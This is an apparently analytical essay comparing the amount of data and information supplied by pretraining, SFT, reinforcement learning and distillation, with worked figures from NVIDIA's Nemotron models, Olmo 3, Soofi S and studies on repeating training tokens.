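Token counts make reinforcement learning look more like pretraining than it is. In pretraining, every token of the corpus corrects the model's prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model already knows what it wrote, and the only news may be whether the answer passed. If the model passes with probability $p$, the average information in that result is

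$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when the model passes half the time. It falls to 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10% and 0.08 at 1%, which is another reason to discard problems that are much too hard or too easy.

John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that SFT supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, while reinforcement learning of this kind supplies a roughly constant amount per rollout, however long the rollout is. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to the growth of AI training. As tasks get longer, a model must generate more text for each score. Ord estimated that the information available per hour of reinforcement learning is a thousand to a million times lower than in pretraining.

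For Nemotron 3 Ultra, 1.5 million pass-or-fail scores would contain at most 1.5 million bits of information, or about 180 kilobytes. That is less than the text of a short novel, though the run may have processed tens of billions of tokens.

If the scores contain so little information, a model should be able to store what it learns from them in a small number of parameters. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab tested this with LoRA, which leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Mehta and Chen (2026) report in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* that even small adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning. This fits the argument but doesn't establish the one-bit figure, because even a small adapter can store far more information than the scores contain.

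One reply is that many scores are richer than a pass or a fail. Mehta and Chen trained adapters on five sets of expert-written tasks, and two of the sets used the reward

$$r = \frac{c + 0.5a}{1.5}$$

where $c$ is the fraction of a rubric's criteria that the response meets and $a$ is 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. With ten criteria, this reward can take eleven values, so it carries at most 3.5 bits. That is an improvement on one bit, but still very little for a response of thousands of tokens.

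Agent tasks give a better reason for doubt. Their transcripts include error messages, files and web pages that the model did not write, and these affect what it learns to do next. The one-bit limit applies only to the score, not to the rest of the transcript. This objection does not apply to mathematics problems that the model solves without tools.

The main objection to counting bits is that they differ in value. Much of the information in a web page concerns wording and incidental facts, while a reinforcement learning score concerns whether the model's own behaviour worked. Ultra's results support this. Between the end of SFT and the end of its main reinforcement learning stage, Ultra improved from 4.8 to 46.3 on a test of avoiding made-up answers and from 55.7 to 82.7 on a customer-service benchmark, but it hardly changed on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, from 85.1 to 84.5. A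 few hundred kilobytes of scores can evidently change how a model uses what it knows, including whether it admits ignorance. They are much less suited to teaching it a large body of new facts.

What the scores measure can matter more than how many there are. Mehta and Chen trained one adapter only on questions about PDF documents. It also improved by 8 points on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks done with software tools, but the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. They trained another adapter on tool-use tasks, with a penalty for changing things it had been told to leave alone. It improved by 12.7 points, and the share of tasks in which it broke a rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5%.

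### When a teacher scores every token

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades every token of the student's own rollouts, gives much more feedback for the same amount of text. In the method NVIDIA used for Ultra, the score for the token at position $t$ is essentially

$$A_t = \log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher would have given it 0.5, the score is +1.6 and the token becomes more probable. If the teacher would have given it only 0.02, the score is −1.6. Per-token scores can therefore correct a rollout at the step where it goes wrong, whereas a single final score pushes all its tokens in the same direction.

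Each distillation batch had 1,024 prompts with one rollout each, and a rollout could run to 192,000 tokens. If every rollout had reached that limit, a batch would have contained about 200 million token scores, compared with 8,192 rollout scores in a batch of Ultra's earlier reinforcement learning. Most batches were probably much smaller, since NVIDIA used single-turn rollouts for most agent tasks. Generating several rollouts per prompt brought no further benefit, presumably because the teacher's probabilities provide the standard of comparison that would otherwise come from the other rollouts for the same prompt.

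Distillation raised Ultra's score for avoiding made-up answers from 46.3 to 78.7, close to the specialist teacher's 87.0. On a very difficult general exam, however, it raised the score only from 25.6 to 26.7, while the teacher scored 32.1. NVIDIA's explanation is that the teacher only gives feedback on text the student generates, so the feedback is of little use if the student rarely produces the kind of reasoning that makes the teacher better. Adding a brief round of SFT on the teacher's data before distillation raised the final score on office tasks from 35.3 to 46.7, but made almost no difference on the exam.

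NVIDIA also tried giving the student more information per token by training it to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, instead of only the token the student had chosen. In preliminary experiments, this produced no improvement and did worse on some agent benchmarks. NVIDIA suspects that the teacher's probabilities become unreliable when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would have written.

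A count of the student's rollouts also leaves out the data used to train the teacher that scores them. Ultra's general reasoning teacher was trained on 40 billion tokens in an additional SFT stage, more than half as many as in Ultra's own SFT. The student never trained on most of that text, but the teacher's score for every token depended on it.

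## How much post-training-style data is now inside pretraining?

About 15% of the tokens in Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining were SFT-style data, such as exam questions with worked answers and programming problems with solutions. That is roughly 3 trillion tokens, more than 40 times the 70 billion in the model's SFT stage. Counting this data as post-training would raise the model's post-training share from 0.35% to 18%. But most of it covers science, mathematics and coding, and very little seems to concern how a model should behave.

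### NVIDIA's pretraining mixtures

GPT-3's pretraining corpus had no category for post-training-style data. By April 2025, *Nemotron-H* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, listed synthetic SFT-style data as one of seven categories in its pretraining mixture. NVIDIA's later reports give percentages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a 120-billion-parameter model, and the report on Ultra both divide the SFT-style data into science, code and general sets, labeled sft-stem, sft-code and sft-general in Ultra's charts.

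One percent of Ultra's 20 trillion pretraining tokens is 200 billion, nearly three times as many tokens as in its whole SFT stage. The table converts the published percentages into tokens. NVIDIA favoured diverse data in each model's long first phase of pretraining and high-quality data in the second phase, which was 5 trillion tokens.

| SFT-style data | Super, first 20 trillion | Super, last 5 trillion | Super, total tokens | Ultra, first 15 trillion | Ultra, last 5 trillion | Ultra, total tokens |
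|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 11.1% | 11.8% | 2.81 trillion | 9.2% | 9.2% | 1.84 trillion |
| Code | 3.3% | 3.9% | 0.86 trillion | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.78 trillion |
| General | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05 trillion | 1.6% | 4.0% | 0.44 trillion |
| All three | 14.6% | 15.8% | 3.71 trillion | 14.7% | 17.1% | 3.06 trillion |

The overall share hardly changed between the two models, but the general data grew from 45 billion tokens to 440 billion. In Ultra, its share more than doubled for the last 5 trillion tokens, when the learning rate was falling.

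The science data may be narrower than its name suggests. *Nemotron 3 Super* labels it "mmlu-sft" in the chart of Super's first phase, after MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. Much of the data may therefore follow that exam's format.

### What the questions contain

One example of how developers make such data is a set of multiple-choice questions that NVIDIA added for Super. NVIDIA had one model write questions similar to the training questions of several public exams. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, answered each question several times and explained its choice. NVIDIA took the most common answer as correct and discarded the attempts that disagreed with it.

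This produced about 3.5 million items and 1.6 billion tokens. The items average about 460 tokens, which is about as long as InstructGPT's demonstrations with their prompts, but the set has 280 times as many tokens as InstructGPT's SFT set. One pass over it would make up less than 0.01% of Super's pretraining tokens.

For Ultra, NVIDIA generated questions and answers from the training sections of many more public data sets. It tested them by continuing the pretraining of an existing model for 100 billion tokens. Adding the new data raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average math score stayed about the same. NVIDIA used the benchmarks' training questions, but not their test questions, to capture task structure and answer format, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the kind of question.

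One of Ultra's new data sets is more closely related to conduct. It consists of multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, which NVIDIA built from two public collections of everyday situations, actions and social norms. A question might be, for example, which response is acceptable when someone finds a lost wallet. NVIDIA first released the questions as part of its SFT data. For Ultra's pretraining, it took a subset and had a model write the reasoning that leads to each answer.

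The earlier release was called Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, so NVIDIA already intended this "SFT data" for pretraining. NVIDIA doesn't give the number of moral questions. The questions also test whether a model can judge a situation someone else faces, which is different from training it to act well when it faces one.

### An itemized corpus

NVIDIA's charts do not show how often training repeated each data set. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the size of each source in Soofi S's training data and the number of passes planned over it. A German research consortium built Soofi S, an open German and English base model, largely from NVIDIA's data.

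Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1 holds about 337 billion tokens, of which 191 billion are mathematics, 59 billion are code and 88 billion are general material. The consortium planned five passes over the mathematics, six over the code and three over the rest, for a total of 1.57 trillion tokens in the first phase. Ultra's 3.06 trillion tokens would equal nine passes over the same collection. NVIDIA also had newer data, so it probably made fewer passes, but Ultra's pretraining may still contain far fewer than 3 trillion unique SFT-style tokens.

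In Soofi S's second training phase, the consortium added data that NVIDIA had released for post-training, including data on agent work, competitive programming, mathematical proofs, following instructions and safety. This and other SFT data totaled about 0.93 trillion tokens. SFT data also made up 73% of the pool for a final phase on long inputs, which processed 101 billion tokens. That phase alone probably included about 73 billion tokens of SFT data, slightly more than Ultra's entire SFT stage.

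The first phase used only 20 trillion tokens of a 23-trillion-token pool, while the second went through its own pool slightly more than once. After adjusting for this, Soofi S processed roughly 2.4 trillion tokens of SFT data, or 9% of its 26.7 trillion. This is an estimate because most of the source sizes come from the data sets' public descriptions and were counted with different tokenizers.

The percentages also depend on how the data is categorized. SFT data makes up 6.8% of the first phase in the itemized list but 3.5% in Droste and colleagues' summary, which has a separate category for reasoning data (10.4%). They seem to have counted some of the SFT data as reasoning data. A reader who saw only the summary would underestimate the SFT data by about half.

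Droste and colleagues expect this early exposure to make the later change to SFT less abrupt. A base model trained this way has already seen more than a trillion tokens in which an answer follows a question, so it should be more likely to answer questions.

### Mid-training

NVIDIA added a mid-training stage of 65.4 billion tokens to Nemotron 3.5 Super to prepare it for long software-engineering tasks. Ordinary pretraining uses inputs that are often too short to hold a whole code repository and its history, and it includes almost no records of agents at work. SFT could supply such records, but most SFT data is synthetic, and NVIDIA found that a very long SFT stage can reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

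*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives the composition:

| Mid-training data | Share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reported software problems, with the code changes that fixed them | 41% | 26.8 billion |
| Whole code repositories | 20% | 13.1 billion |
| Records of agents at work | 10% | 6.5 billion |
| Edit histories and logs from building software | 4% | 2.6 billion |
| Repeated pretraining data | 20% | 13.1 billion |
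| Long-input data from the previous stage | 5% | 3.3 billion |

The agent records are the only SFT-style data, apart from any in the repeated pretraining data. If the repeated data resembles the second-phase mixtures of Super and Ultra, it adds about 2 billion SFT-style tokens. NVIDIA also trained on the agent records as it would in SFT, computing the loss only on the model's own turns.

To measure the effect of mid-training, NVIDIA ran the same experimental SFT of about 33 billion tokens on versions of the model from before and after it. The results depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes an agent's commands to a computer and returns the output. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests whether it can complete tasks in a computer terminal.

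| Test | Without mid-training | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| BrowseComp, web research | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands harness | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Codex harness | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code harness | 53.8 | 58.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Codex harness | 27.0 | 39.7 |

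With OpenHands, NVIDIA's usual harness, mid-training made almost no difference. With five other harnesses, it raised scores by an average of 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.8 on Terminal-Bench. The SFT-only version had learned to fix software but did much worse when the harness changed. The argument about narrow post-training predicts this kind of failure, although here it affects a skill rather than conduct. The agent records came from many harnesses, which may explain the improvement, but the comparison cannot confirm this because the mid-trained version also trained on 65.4 billion extra tokens of several kinds of data.

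Mid-training also lowered the model's score on a test with million-token inputs from 79.9 to 33.5, and NVIDIA needed another 9 billion tokens of long-input training to raise it to 81.0.

The smaller Olmo 3 model was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, equal to 1.7% of its pretraining data. According to Droste and colleagues, the mix includes reworded training questions from standard benchmarks. They put a similar set of 3.3 billion tokens into the second phase of Soofi S, which they call pretraining. The same kind of data is therefore labeled mid-training in one open model and pretraining in another. Droste and colleagues also disclose that contamination affected four parts of their set, a risk whenever developers train on material derived from benchmarks. Even if all of Olmo's mid-training data were in question-and-answer form, it would be only a thirtieth of the SFT-style data in Ultra's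 pretraining.

### Does it help to introduce reasoning data earlier?

NVIDIA cites *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) as its reason for putting SFT-style data into pretraining. The researchers trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline had no reasoning data. For the other three, reasoning data replaced 20% of the corpus, or 200 billion tokens.

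One of the three used Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, which is large and varied but uneven in quality. Another used a smaller collection of 1.2 million carefully selected examples with long reasoning traces, and the third used both. All four models then went through SFT on 4.8 million reasoning examples. Finally, Akter and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the baseline and on the model that had used both collections.

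| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after SFT | Average after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 26.6 | 37.9 |
| None, with twice as much SFT data | – | 34.0 | – |
| Small, selected collection | 55.0 | 37.3 | – |
| Large, varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 | – |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

The averages are comparable within a column but not across columns, because the later tests were harder. After SFT, the baseline was 11 to 24 points behind the other three models. With twice as much SFT data, it was still 3 points behind the weakest of them. After reinforcement learning, it was almost 19 points behind the model that had used both collections. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, that model scored 45.2 and the baseline 12.3.

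Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the models probably did not receive equal amounts of reasoning data. If the SFT examples averaged 10,000 tokens, like those for Olmo 3 Think, one SFT run processed 48 billion tokens. The baseline with doubled SFT would then have seen 96 billion tokens of reasoning data, and the other models 248 billion. The baseline could have scored lower because it saw less reasoning data rather than because it saw the data later. Doubling SFT may also have helped less than it appears to, since the gain is 4 points instead of 7 when measured from the 29.9 that Akter and colleagues report elsewhere for the baseline after SFT on the selected collection.

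The comparison between the two collections has a similar problem. Each of the 1.2 million selected examples would have to be about 167,000 tokens long to fill 200 billion tokens without repetition, so training must have repeated them many times. The modest result from these examples may be due to this repetition as well as to their lack of variety.

For SFT itself, the selected collection worked much better than the varied one. The three models that had seen reasoning data in pretraining averaged 45.0 with the selected collection and 31.5 with the varied one. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, the varied collection did better, scoring 54.6 against 43.6. IFEval is the closest thing to a test of conduct in the study, and this result suggests that the best data for reasoning is not necessarily the best for teaching a model to follow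 instructions.

### How the boundary changes the ratio

Suppose that a model has $T$ pretraining tokens and $A$ post-training tokens, and that $q$ of the pretraining tokens are in post-training style. Moving them across the line changes the post-training share from $A/T$ to

$$S = \frac{A + q}{T - q}$$

If we count only SFT as post-training, Ultra's $A$ is 0.07 trillion tokens, $T$ is 20 trillion and $q$ is 3.06 trillion. The share rises from 0.35% to 18.5%.

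The table applies the same calculation to two other models. For Olmo 3, the disputed data is all of mid-training, which the first column adds to the pretraining total. Droste and colleagues describe only the base version of Soofi S, which has had no post-training.

| Model | Disputed data | Share if it counts as pretraining | Share if it counts as post-training | Shares if it counts separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
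| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.06 trillion tokens | 0.35% | 18.5% | SFT 0.41%, disputed data 18.1% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 100 billion tokens | 0.75% | 2.5% | SFT 0.77%, disputed data 1.7% |
| Soofi S, base model | About 2.4 trillion tokens | 0% | About 10% | SFT 0%, disputed data about 10% |

Counting the disputed data separately is the most informative method. Counting it all as pretraining data hides a large change since GPT-3, while counting it all as post-training data implies that a base model went through a stage it never did. No method separates the two kinds of data perfectly, because ordinary web pages have always included quizzes, forums and solved homework problems.

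Whether SFT-style data counts as pretraining or post-training also affects the argument about weight, in which a large pretraining set pulls a model back from its alignment training. For Ultra's SFT, the ratio $k$ of pretraining to post-training data falls from 285 to about 5 if the SFT-style data counts as post-training. But the lower ratio could apply only to what that data teaches. Training on 3 trillion tokens of solved problems might make a model's mathematics harder to disturb, but it would not obviously do the same for the model's willingness to refuse a dangerous request.

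### Skill and conduct

Science and code make up 86% of the SFT-style data in Ultra's pretraining, and mathematics and code make up 83% in the first phase of Soofi S. NVIDIA says mid-training for Nemotron 3.5 Super "leaves behavior shaping to post-training". In experiments, researchers have added documents about AI conduct to pretraining, but the large mixtures described here have no category for such documents.

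The general data is harder to classify, and NVIDIA does not break it down further. Ultra's contains 440 billion tokens, six times as many as the SFT stage, so even a small fraction devoted to conduct could exceed all the safety examples in SFT. The second phase of Soofi S is clearer evidence that some conduct data has moved into pretraining, because it included safety data from a collection NVIDIA had released for post-training.

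Skill data can also teach conduct indirectly, which is why NVIDIA filtered bad habits out of the software-repair records in Ultra's SFT. In solved-problem data, nearly every question gets an answer, so a model practices answering far more than admitting that it doesn't know. Ultra's results fit this pattern, since it still did very badly at avoiding made-up answers after SFT and improved sharply with reinforcement learning.

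## What do the published figures leave out?

Published figures usually leave out how many times a developer repeated its data and how much other data it used to choose or write that data. Most closed models have no published figures. Readers can correct for repetition when a developer describes it, and for a recent open model the correction can double the post-training share. The other omissions are harder to quantify.

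### Repeats inside a single epoch

A pretraining total usually counts tokens processed, so a page used three times in training is counted three times. An SFT total usually counts each example once, even if training repeats it. Dividing the SFT total by the pretraining total therefore makes post-training look smaller than it would if both totals included repeats or both left them out.

For Olmo 3 Think 7B, this mismatch gives an SFT share of 0.38%, half the 0.77% share of tokens processed. The model made only one pass over the pretraining mix, but the mix contains many copies of the same text, so counting unique tokens on both sides also gives a share above 0.38%.

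Ettinger and colleagues started with a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and then decided how much of each source to use. A ratio above 1 in the table means the mix repeats some of that source.

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mix | Mix divided by pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
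| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

Code, mathematical pages and arXiv papers account for at least 419 billion repeated tokens, or 7% of the mix. The mix therefore holds at most 5.5 trillion unique tokens, and the SFT share in unique tokens is at least 0.41%. The general web pages contain repeats too, although their ratio is below 1, because Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages by topic and quality, dropped the worst and copied the best up to seven times. In their example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each.

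Training for K2-V2, the open model with 70 billion parameters, seems to have repeated more data. Its developers weighted each page by its number of copies on the web, which they treated as a rough sign of quality. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that a page with two to five copies counts three times, and one with more than a thousand counts ten times. Pages with a weight of three or more make up 37% of the mix. Dividing each group's share by its weight reduces that 37% to about 10%, so roughly 27% of the mix, or 3.4 trillion of 12.3 trillion tokens, would be repeats. This assumes that the published shares already include the weights and that training made one pass over the mix.

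Few developers publish enough detail to distinguish the number of tokens a model processed in training from the number of unique tokens in its data. The research group Epoch AI keeps a table of open models that tries to separate the two counts. For Meta's LLaMA-65B, it reduces 1.4 trillion processed tokens to 1.34 trillion unique ones, but for Alibaba's Qwen-72B it assumes a single pass through the data. Its note on Nemotron-4 340B leaves open whether the last trillion of the model's 9 trillion tokens was new text or part of a second pass. The table's total of 379 billion tokens for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, includes 13 billion from fine-tuning, so using that total as the pretraining figure counts post-training data as pretraining data.

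### What is a repeated token worth?

A second reading of a page teaches a model something, though usually less than a new page would. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the difference by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and for as many as 1,500 epochs. They fitted the formula

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

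where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass and $D'$ is the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. The constant $R^*$ came out at about 15.

The idea behind the formula is that each pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which uses the formula to compare two kinds of language model, writes the total for $E$ epochs as a geometric series:

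$$D' = U\sum_{k=1}^{E}(1-\delta)^{k-1} = U\,\frac{1-(1-\delta)^E}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the fraction of value lost with each pass, and the exponential version is a close approximation.

Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens. Four passes over them process 400 billion tokens and are worth about 372 billion fresh ones. Sixteen passes process 1.6 trillion tokens but are worth only 1.05 trillion fresh ones. Further passes never raise the value above that of 1.6 trillion fresh tokens.

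| Passes over the data | Value, in passes over fresh text | Value per token processed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 93% |
| 7 | 5.95 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 50 | 15.4 | 31% |

In one of the largest comparisons, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss on held-out text only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

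By this formula, even Olmo 3's seven passes over some web pages were worth 85% as much as training on the same amount of new data, and its two passes over the SFT data were worth nearly as much as two passes over new data. Adjusting both the pretraining and SFT totals for repetition leaves the SFT share close to the 0.77% that comes from counting tokens processed, and well above the usual 0.38%. However, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained from scratch on web text, so applying it to SFT is a guess.

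A later test was less favourable to heavy repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, first trained models on varying amounts of fresh text. For each repeated run, they then looked up the amount of fresh text, $U_{\text{eq}}$, that gave the same loss. The average value of a repeated token is

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens processed. If four passes over 1 billion tokens did as well as one pass over 3.4 billion, for example, the 3 billion repeated tokens would have done the work of 2.4 billion new ones, and $\eta$ would be 0.8.

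A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, which agrees with the older formula. After that the value fell faster. Chai and Xiong estimate the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. They measured it at four to five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten for models trained on 300. The 2023 formula for the value of data would put the halfway point at about 25 epochs.

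The older formula also can't represent harmful repetition, since $D'$ never falls below $U$. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the model ended up worse than after a single pass over the same text. Nearly all of these runs combined many epochs with little unique text per parameter. With a fixed corpus, larger models have less unique text per parameter, so the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.

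Most of these models were tiny by current standards, so applying their results to Olmo 3 is tentative. Its smaller model had about 850 pretraining tokens per parameter, which gives an $R_c$ of roughly 14 epochs, twice the limit of seven. By this measure too, its repeated pages probably kept most of their value.

Even a complete list of epochs would not show the order of the repeats, which also matters. With the number of tokens and passes held constant, replaying pieces of the corpus several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text. At modest repeat counts, extra epochs and too little unique data together rarely raise the loss by even half that much. Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents also made the results worse.

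Four well-mixed passes over the data at 20 tokens per parameter raise the loss by only 0.01 to 0.03 bits per byte, according to Chai and Xiong's fitted formula.

### Repeating fine-tuning data

Repetition can help SFT far more than these results suggest. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Olmo 3 7B on samples of the model's own SFT data, all with long reasoning traces. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200, with one example per update, and varied the number of distinct examples. Training 128 times on 400 examples beat training once on 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points on mathematics and science tests.

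| Epochs | Different examples | Average score, Olmo 3 7B | Average score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 12.4 |

Much of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers. Olmo completed 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. Scores stopped improving once the model had memorized its training examples almost perfectly, and the smaller Qwen model then got much worse. Training on traces that reached the wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the model was learning to reason at length and stop, rather than learning new mathematics.

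Other researchers put the useful number of epochs much lower. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of Baseten, which trains and runs models for customers, tested SFT on four customers' data sets. After about two epochs, the loss on held-out examples rose, answer quality stopped improving and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding new examples lowered the loss but hardly changed the best number of epochs. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) similarly reports that ordinary SFT starts to overfit between the second and fourth epochs.

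The two sets of results are partly based on different measures. Held-out loss also rose in the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, while the benchmark scores kept improving, much as human ratings of InstructGPT's baseline did over sixteen epochs. But the decline in instruction-following that O'Neill and colleagues found is a real drawback, and a mathematics benchmark would not detect it.

Repeating training examples may also do harm that appears only when training continues. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions, used about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions, used once each. Both solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained each copy for one epoch on ordinary instructions unrelated to mathematics. The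 accuracy of the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other copy's stayed at 94.8%.

A third copy of the model was trained on the same 579 problems equally often, but with a new solution each time, and its performance did not drop. The damage therefore came from repeating the text, not from the small number of problems. Many problems in Olmo 3's SFT set appear up to sixteen times with different solutions, which this result suggests is much safer than repeating one solution sixteen times.

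The size of the effect is uncertain. In a harsher version of the test, the additional loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points depending on the run and the problems. Sheikh trained an adapter rather than the whole model, and then kept training the same adapter. When Sheikh instead merged it into the model and started a new one, the ordinary instructions did no damage. The lost ability also came back almost completely after five updates of reasoning training.

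### Repeating a small data set during pretraining

A small data set may tolerate more repetition when a developer scatters it through pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tests this with collections of chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs that a developer would normally save for fine-tuning. DatologyAI, the data company behind the paper, trained models with one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Every collection held about 300 million tokens. In the heaviest mixture, the collection supplied 5% of the pretraining tokens, so the model read it about 33 times:

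$$\frac{0.05 \times 200 \text{ billion}}{300 \text{ million}} \approx 33$$

All the models were then fine-tuned on the same collection. Loss on held-out text from the collection began to rise after roughly five epochs, whether or not the model had been trained on the collection before. But the models that had already been trained on it 33 times finished with a lower loss than those first trained on it during fine-tuning, and they retained more of their general knowledge.

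DatologyAI's explanation is that every pretraining batch mixes the special data with general text. Each update has to fit both, which makes it harder for the model to memorize the small set of special data. In fine-tuning, the batches contain only the special data.

Loss improved by only 0.8% to 2.0%, but for mathematical proofs this was enough for the smaller model to beat one with three billion parameters. When less special data was available, introducing it later in pretraining worked better.

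Five epochs is not a fixed limit for fine-tuning either. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that models could train on the same fine-tuning data up to 64 times before overfitting. Those models had fewer than a thousand steps of pretraining, so the result may not apply to larger ones. The safe number of repeats evidently depends on the model, the data and the training settings.

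The ratio of post-training to pretraining data depends heavily on whether repeated tokens are counted once or each time they are read. DatologyAI's 300 million tokens equal 0.15% of the pretraining total if they count once, and 5% if every reading counts. The five or six passes planned for Soofi S over mathematics and code in SFT format are far fewer than DatologyAI's 33. None of these experiments used data about a model's conduct, so they can't show whether examples of honesty or refusal could be repeated as often without harm.

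### Data that shapes a model without appearing in the total

Developers discard most of the text they collect. For the web part of Olmo 3's corpus, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents. Simple filters for language, length, spam and adult content cut this to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mix contains at most 3.15 billion web documents, about one in 80 of the original number.

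Ettinger and colleagues used some post-training data to choose which pages to keep for pretraining. They trained a classifier on positive examples that included sets of instructions with answers and WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Pages that resembled these examples scored higher, and high-scoring pages could appear in the mix up to seven times. The conversations therefore influenced the selection of trillions of pretraining tokens, although the pretraining total doesn't include them.

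Developers also use text in experiments, and choosing a good training set can take much more of it than training on that set. To choose the proportions of the mix, the institute trained about five models for every category of data, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens per model. For the 24 web topics alone, that would be 120 models and 360 billion tokens. The institute also made 80 short training runs to compare sources of mathematics for mid-training. A standard run took 10 billion tokens, so these runs may have used up to 800 billion, eight times the size of the mid-training set they helped to choose. The finished model didn't learn directly from any of these experiments, so their tokens should not be added to its total.

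Developers can also reuse data that an earlier project discarded. The mid-training mix includes 1.1 billion tokens of SFT data from Tulu 3, the institute's earlier project. Ettinger and colleagues drew them from an expanded set that included examples the earlier project had filtered out, so a reader could not learn of these examples from the published size of Tulu 3's SFT set.

Data generated by other models is the hardest part to count. Olmo 3's mid-training mix includes nine sources of reasoning traces, totaling 8.3 billion tokens, and several contain traces from models such as Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages into another 5.6 billion tokens.

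Each of those teachers had its own pretraining and post-training. When Qwen3 rewrites a page, its wording and the way it explains things reflect trillions of tokens that Olmo never processed. Adding the teacher's whole corpus to the student's would greatly exaggerate what the student received, but leaving it out understates how much the student's data depends on the teacher. The same is true of the SFT sets of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, in which other companies' models wrote most of the answers.

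Rewriting also makes it less clear what counts as a unique token. For one mathematics set, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a public benchmark. With solutions and discussions, the set came to 1.14 billion tokens, all of which count as unique.

The public also doesn't know how many user conversations enter training for current products, or at which stage. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on some consumer conversations, depending on the user's settings. For the earlier InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues did count the prompts that OpenAI's customers supplied.

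### What closed laboratories publish

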